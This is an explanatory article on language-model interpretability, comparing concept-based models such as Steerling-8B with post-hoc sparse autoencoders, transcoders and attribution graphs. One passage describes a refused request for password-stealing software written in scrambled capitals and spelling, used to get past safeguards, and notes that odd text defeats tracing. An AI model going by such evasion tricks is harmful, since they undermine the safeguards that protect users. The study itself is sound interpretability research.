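# Interpretable-by-Design Language Models and Post-Hoc Sparse Dictionary Learning Compared

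## What does it mean to build a decomposition in, or to extract one afterwards?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, in terms a person can check. This is hard for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody writes the rules they run on. Developers choose an architecture. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well, but it doesn't label what the weights do.

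To make sense of a language model, researchers look for a decomposition, a way of writing the model's internal state or computation as a combination of separate parts, each simple enough to describe. Developers can build a decomposition in by designing and training the model so that its own computation runs through the parts. They can also extract one post hoc by training a standard model first and then fitting a decomposition to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened post-hoc work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would let people explain known safety problems more systematically, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those in future models.

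### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two components: attention, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Each component adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular text, whether in the residual stream or in the neurons, are called its activations.

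After the last layer, an output head turns the final vector *h* into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit for token *y* is the dot product *h* · *W<sub>y</sub>*, where *W<sub>y</sub>* is the output head's row for that token. This matters for interpretability because if someone can write *h* as a sum of named parts, the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from each part.

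### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, but in language models few seem to respond to only one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and we learn very little about what the model was processing from the fact that it fired.

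The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A feature here is a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to observe this. Its task was to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with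 their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The five directions, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, are each one unit long. If only A is present, a reading along A gives 1, readings along its neighbours B and E give about 0.31, and readings along C and D give about −0.81, which the ReLU removes. A slightly raised threshold filters out the false 0.31. If A and C are present together, however, their sum points exactly along B with a strength of about 0.62, so the vector is identical to one produced by a weak B alone. Packing features this way therefore works only when such collisions are rare, that is, when each feature is absent most of the time. The neurons are the two coordinate axes, and they are polysemantic. For example, an axis that lies along A also responds to B and E.

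A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. This makes the superposition hypothesis plausible for real models, which have many dimensions, but it is still unproven. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) rates the idea that features correspond to straight directions as at best a useful approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A feature can be both rare and safety-critical, and nothing in the usual training objective reserves clean directions for the features people care about.

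Superposition is not the only reason a neuron responds to several features, so a designer who wants readable parts has to do more than prevent it. Bricken and colleagues considered a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that token right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the training penalty, where lower is better) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. When the same team forced real models to activate only one neuron at a time, there were still neurons that responded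 to more than one feature.

### The two routes

If neurons are the wrong units, other directions may be the right ones. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the text at hand, and *b* is a constant offset. Only a few of the *f*'s should differ from zero on any given text. The sign in the middle is "approximately equal", and the gap it allows for is the residual, the portion of the activation that the decomposition leaves unexplained. Once somebody pairs a feature with a description that a person can recognise and check, it becomes a concept.

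Post-hoc methods fit an equation of this kind to a finished model. The main tools are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, and transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input in a similarly sparse way. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on individual neurons in 2022 and 2023, and polysemanticity then led the field to SAEs. To build a decomposition in, a developer might add a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that the prediction must pass through, or train a weight-sparse transformer, in which almost all weights are zero and each unit has few connections to trace.

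*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, offers a test for telling built-in methods from post-hoc ones. A method is built-in, or "intrinsic", if its interpretable parts lie on the computation path, so that changing them changes the output. A probe fails this test because it is a separate classifier that detects some property in a model's activations, and the model runs exactly the same without it. The survey sorts intrinsic designs into five paradigms: functional transparency (operations with a readable mathematical form), concept alignment (internal variables that correspond to human concepts), representational decomposability (separate subspaces for separate factors), explicit modularisation (distinct modules, with a router that picks among them)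 and latent sparsity induction (training pressure that leaves few pathways active).

### A line of degree

The survey's test separates the two approaches less clearly than it seems to. Features that researchers extract afterwards can also change the output. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a finished model, forced it to its highest observed value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, and report that the effect on the output matched the feature's label. That leaves only the other half of the test, the computation path, to separate the approaches, and researchers routinely put SAEs on that path too. They insert an SAE into the forward pass, the run from input to output, and replace the original activations with its reconstruction. During that run, everything the later layers receive from that point has passed through the dictionary.

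In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) describes the resulting increase in the model's prediction loss as a key measure of SAE quality. For the last 25 million training tokens, he trains the SAE to match the original model's predictions as well as its activations, which reduces the increase by 20–50%. Adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights, give similar gains. As more training happens with the dictionary in place, the result looks less like a description of a finished model and more like a model with a dictionary in it.

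Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoder features. The best version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by choosing only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, they can make the outputs match exactly by adding the missing errors back in, but they warn that equal outputs do not guarantee equal mechanisms. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) raises the same worry about SAEs trained inside the running model, and adds a penalty for activations that drift from the original's in later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known answer, where the transcoders could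 rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts and still produce the same output.

Splicing a learned dictionary into a model produces a second model. The second model computes with the dictionary's parts, but showing that the original does too requires separate evidence.

Built-in decompositions can also leave part of a model's computation unexplained. Many concept-based designs add a side channel, an unlabelled pathway that carries information the named concepts miss, because performance suffers without one. Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as intrinsic, but say that the designs trade some structural fidelity for capability. If the side channel carries most of the information, the named concepts can be part of the computation yet have little effect on the output. How reliably the structure holds also depends on where the designer imposes it. In *The Standard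 Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) distinguish a constraint in the loss, which only encourages a model to be interpretable, from a constraint in the architecture, which holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

For any method, it seems most useful to ask whether the model people actually use is the one that contains the decomposition's parts, and how much of the computation bypasses those parts. When the decomposition is built in, the first answer is yes by construction and only the second question needs evidence, whereas an extracted decomposition needs evidence on both.

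### Four yardsticks

Researchers have no agreed metric for judging a decomposition, which Gao and colleagues list as a central open problem. They also note that common proxies such as sparsity do not guarantee that a person can understand the parts. Comparing built-in and extracted decompositions takes at least four measures.

The capability tax is the performance a model loses, or the extra compute it needs, because it has to be interpretable. Safety researchers care about it mostly because developers compete on capability. If interpretable models are much weaker, developers will use uninterpretable ones for the riskiest work. (A weak but interpretable model could still be worth studying, as Bricken and colleagues remark.) Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that it is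 small and does not grow with scale, and Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of model design. Both teams rely on models they built themselves, Madsen and Ismail's team at the company Guide Labs. Extracting a decomposition afterwards leaves the original model unchanged, so there is no tax unless someone runs the model with the decomposition spliced in.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model's parts. The definition refers to interventions because, as Madsen and colleagues stress, a probe can show that information is present in the activations without establishing that the model uses it. A safety researcher who wants to suppress a dangerous tendency by turning a feature down needs that feature to be a cause of the tendency. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic-script feature directly. In the example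 they show, removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token.

Even when the explained parts are faithful, they may account for only a fraction of what the model does. Coverage is the share of a prediction that they account for. If named concepts supplied seven of the ten points in a logit, the other three would come from the residual or a side channel, and someone who watched only the concepts would not see what produced them. Partial coverage might be tolerable for most uses, but it is a poor basis for ruling something out, since a harmful computation could run in the unexplained part. Barbiero and colleagues set the strictest standard, under which holding the concepts fixed must determine the output.

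The remaining question is whether a concept's label accurately describes what the feature responds to. An alarm for deception is useless if its feature responds to, for example, fiction about liars. The Arabic-script feature matches its label only partly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so the label is reliable only at high activations. The feature also missed some cases of the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fired instead. Barbiero and colleagues propose testing labels by changing the input. If a person would say that an edit makes an apple bigger, the model's score for "size" should go up.

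Raw neurons are a useful test of these criteria because they meet all but one. Using them doesn't reduce the model's capability, they lie on the computation path, changing them changes the output, and together they account for everything an MLP layer does. But they are hard to label accurately, and both building a decomposition in and extracting one afterwards are meant to solve that problem.

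## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders extract features from a finished model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses the labelling problem by describing a layer with far more units than the layer has neurons, while letting only a few units be active on any token. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each unit can then represent one property. Researchers train the SAE as a separate network on the finished model's recorded activations.

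### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first pick a location in the finished model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the output of an MLP. They run the model over a large body of text and save the activation vector *x* at that location for every token. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. That is roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia.

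An encoder then turns each vector into a list of feature strengths:

*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

If *x* has *n* numbers, *f* has *m*, with *m* much larger than *n*. Each row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> belongs to one feature. The dot product of that row with *x*, plus a constant, gives a reading of how strongly the feature is present, and the function σ sets most of the readings to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left:

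*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

This is the sum of feature directions from the previous section in compact form. The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, *b*<sub>dec</sub> is the constant offset, and *x* − *x̂* is the residual. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (a penalty for active features)

averaged over the saved activations. The first term is the squared length of the residual, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

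Shu and colleagues point out that without a sparsity rule, an SAE could reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them. For example, it could assign two features to each neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the features would be as hard to label as the neurons.

### Three rules for keeping few features active

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. To see why this matters, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, *d*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), *d*₂ = (1, 0) and *d*₃ = (0, 1). On one token, the model adds 0.9*d*₁ and 0.5*d*₂, giving the activation *x* = (1.04, 0.72).

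If the SAE can use only one feature, the best choice is *d*₁ at a strength of 1.2, the dot product of *x* and *d*₁. The reconstruction, (0.72, 0.96), has a squared length of 1.44, which is 90% of *x*'s 1.6. But it omits one of the two true features and gives the other a strength that is a third too high. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

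A TopK SAE works this way. It keeps the *K* largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. With *K* = 2 it could recover the true pair exactly, but it could also write *x* as 1.04 of *d*₂ plus 0.72 of *d*₃. Both answers use two features and leave no residual, so the training objective doesn't favour the right one. *K* is also hard to choose, because nobody knows how many features a real model uses on a given token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test on synthetic data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *K* = 20 and 23.4% with *K* = 50. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

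The older L1 rule penalizes the total strength of the active features, α(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The true pair has a total of 1.4 and the false pair 1.76, so L1 favours the true pair here. But it also makes training underestimate the strength of every feature, an effect called shrinkage. With α = 0.32, the loss is lowest at strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.5. Gated SAEs reduce shrinkage by using one set of weights to select the active features and another to estimate their strength, and applying the L1 penalty only to the first. L1 also needs directions of a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

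JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Readings above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is λ for each active feature, however strong it is. In the example, adding *d*₂ at its true strength removes a squared error of 0.16, so it lowers the loss whenever λ is below 0.16. The penalty does not then reduce the feature's strength. Training is harder because the number of active features changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so developers use an approximate slope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. It also penalises features that are active too often, and reports that an aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

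These calculations assume that the SAE finds the best strengths for each activation, but its encoder has to estimate them with one dot product per feature. To get *f*₁ right for every mixture of *d*₁ and *d*₂, the encoder must compute it as 1.25 times the second coordinate. For the activation (0, 1), which is *d*₃ alone, it would then set *f*₁ to 1.25 even though *d*₁ is absent. So a feature can activate wrongly even when the dictionary contains all the right directions, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat encoder error as a separate problem from a bad dictionary.

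### How the features get their names

Training produces numbered features with no labels. To name one, researchers usually collect passages on which it is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens highlighted. They drew four passages from each of ten bands of activation strength, which makes a label less likely to fit only the strongest activations.

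The usual way to score a label is to check whether it predicts when the feature is active. In a detection test, a language model reads the label and sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Paulo and colleagues used 50 of each, so guessing would be right about half the time. In a simulation test, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score reflects how closely its predictions track the real values. This takes more compute, and the team scored only 50 features per dictionary that way, compared with 500 for detection.

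A label can pass such tests and still be wrong, because telling active passages from unrelated ones is easy. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected examples, and as better supported if it predicts activity on unseen passages. They give their top grade to labels that also pass tests on near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues ran an unusually strict check on the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses for addition, by testing every sum of two numbers below 100. They found that one feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Based on ordinary text, they had thought it meant that a sum ends in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

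The sparsity penalty itself causes some labelling errors. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes a component for the initial L, the SAE can represent both facts with that one feature, and it lowers its penalty by leaving the general feature off. Researchers call this absorption. Someone checking the general feature would find the label "begins with L" accurate almost everywhere, and would wrongly conclude that "lion" begins with some other letter because the feature is inactive there. For a monitor meant to detect a dangerous property, a missed case like this matters more than a false alarm.

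Even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) distinguish a feature's encoder row, which reads from the model, from its decoder direction, which writes to it. They multiply the decoder direction by the model's output head to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features promoted a coherent group of tokens, while more than half of last-layer features did. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but they also tested the result by removing features. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature that passed the cut-offs changed the logit of its main token more than removing a comparable feature that failed.

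### Transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, and says little about how a layer gets from one state to the next. If researchers fit one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the features on the two sides connect only through the MLP's own polysemantic neurons, and the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP's neurons. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output *y*:

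*ŷ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>) + *b*<sub>dec</sub>, trained to minimise ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖²

with a sparsity rule as before. An earlier transcoder feature now writes a known direction into the residual stream, and a later one reads a known direction from it. The dot product of the two directions gives the strength of their direct connection, as long as attention and the rescaling steps between layers are held constant.

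Sparsity limits how closely a transcoder can match an MLP. With 32 features active, a small change in the input can move the transcoder's output along at most 32 directions, whereas it can move an MLP's output along many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a term *W*<sub>skip</sub>*x*, the input multiplied by a matrix, to the transcoder's output. In this skip transcoder, the matrix can approximate the roughly linear part of the MLP's computation, and the features can represent the rest.

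Researchers compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs in four small models. They trained each dictionary on 8 billion tokens of text. With 32 features active at a time, the labels for the skip transcoders' features scored higher than those for the SAEs' features on every model.

| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder |
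|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Most of the gain seems to come from predicting the MLP's output instead of reconstructing it. On Pythia 160M, a transcoder reached 78.7% on detection even without a skip term. The skip term mainly improves accuracy, since the model's prediction loss rises less when the skip transcoder replaces the MLP.

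Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and use transcoders instead. Their evidence for that location is fairly strong, though the same model wrote and graded the labels, and the largest model they tested has only about 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Transcoders were no better than SAEs on absorption. The skip matrix also carries part of the MLP's output without passing it through any labelled feature, much like the side channels in interpretable-by-design models. Label scores don't measure this drawback, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting the matrix to future work.

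### Cross-layer transcoders

Fitting a separate transcoder to each layer tends to produce long chains of near-duplicate features. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven features in successive layers that all stood for Copenhagen. To shorten such chains, they used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers *k* up to ℓ:

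*ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>*k*≤ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>*k*→ℓ</sup>*f*<sup>*k*</sup>

All the layers are trained together to minimize the sum of their errors. On the Copenhagen prompt, the repeated features collapsed into features at layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the computation easier to read but risks introducing the false shortcuts described earlier.

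A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder matrix for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the model's number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours.

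### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can use transcoder features to trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to an output token. Ameisen and colleagues record the steps in an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another.

They begin with the model described earlier, in which transcoder features replace every MLP. Its answers often differ from the original model's because its errors build up from layer to layer.

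They then correct it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token's position draws on each earlier one. They freeze these patterns at their recorded values, along with the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations. At every layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. These constants, called error nodes, make the outputs match on this one prompt.

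With attention and rescaling frozen, one feature affects another in proportion to its strength. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *f*<sub>*s*</sub> · *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

where the weight *w* adds up every route from the directions *s* writes to the direction *t* reads, whether through the residual stream or through frozen attention. A feature with a strength of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5, for example, contributes 2. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its reading before the threshold, so the graph accounts fully for why each feature is active. Besides features, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens.

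Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output, then keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Researchers then group related features by hand, because no automatic method has worked well enough.

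*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

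An edit like this should change only the chosen features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the usual method for transcoders, which is to add *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*f*′ − *f*) to the MLP's real output, where *f*′ holds the new strengths. Replacing the output with the transcoder's edited prediction would also remove the residual, and researchers couldn't tell which change had caused the effect.

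With attention frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located that word, which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise leads back to option B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen during their interventions, so those tests can't reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

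Error nodes leave a different gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace the origin of the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like it in training. This is a problem for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

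### From 4,000 features to 30 million

The first dictionaries for language models were small. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) developed the method in parallel. Later in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among their newest models. Shu and colleagues describe a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that responded to sycophantic praise and a GPT-4 feature that responded to remarks about human flaws. By March 2025, Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

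Those dictionaries belong to closed models, and outside researchers depend on dictionaries released publicly for open models. The original Gemma Scope of 2024 contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. Google DeepMind said it took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December, is one of the largest public suites so far. According to McDougall and colleagues, it has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the widest, at four selected layers of each model, have about a million. The team also fine-tuned a second version of each dictionary for the chat-trained model, using that model's own replies to users' questions.

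Other groups have released transcoders for more model families. Those for Alibaba's Qwen 3 have 163,840 features each, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also uses sets for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can turn such dictionaries into graphs with an open library that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* introduced in May 2025.

Cross-layer transcoders are still rare because training them takes so much compute. Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, even though the team reduced the compute needed by starting from features it had already trained for single layers. For the larger Gemma 3 models, users of the suite have to build their graphs from single-layer transcoders, which makes the chains longer.

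## How does a language model built on named concepts work?

Developers of concept-based models draw up a list of named concepts, label the training data with them, and train the model to use them in its predictions. With sparse autoencoders and transcoders, researchers instead find the features first and then look for names for them.

### From classifiers to open-ended text

Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced the concept bottleneck model for classification. It works in two steps:

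*x* → *c* → *y*

A network turns the input *x* into a list of scores *c*, one for each concept, and a second function predicts the label *y* from those scores alone. In a bird classifier, for example, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape. The second function is linear in the original design, so the prediction is a weighted sum that shows how much each concept contributed. Training requires the correct concepts and label for every example, and it penalises errors in both.

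A strict concept bottleneck can work for a classifier because a few facts may be enough to determine the label. Predicting the next token of ordinary text takes much more information, including grammar, spelling, names, numbers and how far the sentence has got. In a strict bottleneck, two passages with the same concept scores must get the same prediction. "The striker passed the" and "The striker passed the ball to" are both about football, but they need different next words. Adding more topics to the list of concepts wouldn't help much, because the two passages have the same topic.

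Training can also get around the restriction and make the labels unreliable. Because the scores are usually fractions rather than yes-or-no answers, they can come to carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. An explanation could correctly measure that variable's effect on the output and still mislead anyone who relied on its name.

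In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language models for specific tasks. They used ChatGPT to define the concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for sorting news stories. Madsen and colleagues rate such lists as high quality but far too narrow for a general model. The Backpack language models of Hewitt and colleagues (2023) use no named concepts. Each token has several learned "sense vectors", and the model predicts from a weighted sum of them. This works for any text, but someone still has to find out what each vector means, as with SAE features.

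Ismail and colleagues (2024) kept the named concepts in their generative models and added an unlabelled side channel. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, applies this idea at a much larger scale. Guide Labs announced the model in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report later that year. All the figures below come from the company, and outsiders would struggle to reproduce them because Guide Labs initially released code for running the model but not for training it.

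### Atlas, the concept library

A general model needs concepts for almost anything people write about. No existing concept library was broad enough, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas to create one. Atlas started with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions and answers, and split them into 44 million chunks. Each chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long in ordinary text and 256 in mathematics and code. An open model from Mistral then tagged each chunk with its subject, purpose and tone. The tags for one passage about the game Pokémon included "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

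The team then turned the tags into concepts. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together, and discarded about 17,000 that the Mistral model rated as incoherent. The same model gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left just over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* notes that this library stays the same across model sizes and training runs.

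The full list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe content, some 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and 8 cover what Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant categories. Eight is a small number for a model that Guide Labs promotes as a way to replace thousands of safety training examples with concept steering, although content concepts can also cover dangerous subjects. The mix of concepts follows the training text, and 38% of them fall under science.

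Finally, the team trained a small annotator network to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. A language model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted held-out chunks, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means "moderately present". The average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for labels derived directly from the tags. Steerling trains on the annotator's labels as ground truth, even though they are noisy.

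Madsen and colleagues also checked the names with people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and rated 17% as incoherent. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names taken from other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. Atlas seems to name groups of text at least as well as people do from the same evidence. But the study tested the names against training text, so it can't show that what Steerling later learns for a concept matches the name.

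### The concept module

In an ordinary transformer, the final vector *h* goes straight to the output head. Steerling has a concept module between the two. It comes after all 32 layers of the transformer, just before the output head, and it writes *h* as a sum of three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The known part, *k̂*, comes from the named concepts. A small network reads *h* and gives each concept *i* an activation *k*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding *K*<sub>*i*</sub>, a learned direction with 4,096 numbers, the same length as *h*. The known part is the sum of the embeddings, each multiplied by its activation:

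*k̂* = *k*₁*K*₁ + *k*₂*K*₂ + …

The unknown part, *û*, is a sum of the same form over unnamed directions. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h* after subtracting the other two.

Because the output head is linear, the logit for any token *y* splits the same way:

*ℓ*<sub>*y*</sub> = *k̂* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub> + *û* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub> + *ε* · *W*<sub>*y*</sub>

Suppose the logit for "goal" is 10. If a football concept has an activation of 0.9 and the dot product of its embedding with *W*<sub>goal</sub> is 5, the concept contributes 4.5. The other named concepts might add 1.5, the unknown part 3 and the residual 1.

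Only the concepts in the known part of the module have names, so Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes too far when it describes the module as "an architectural bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Adding the residual also restores *h* exactly, so during inference the output head receives the same vector it would receive without the module. Any pressure to rely on the named concepts therefore has to come from training. The team tried leaving the residual out of a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters, but decided that this reduced capability too much.

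Steerling has 101,196 unknown concepts (strictly features, since they have no descriptions), three for every known one. The team tried five for every known one and saw no measurable gain. To save parameters, they build every unknown embedding from the same 256 directions, which makes this part of the module about 15 times smaller. This also restricts *û* to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, so whatever the known concepts miss in the other dimensions has to go into the residual. In a test on the smaller model, this restriction increased the residual's share of the prediction.

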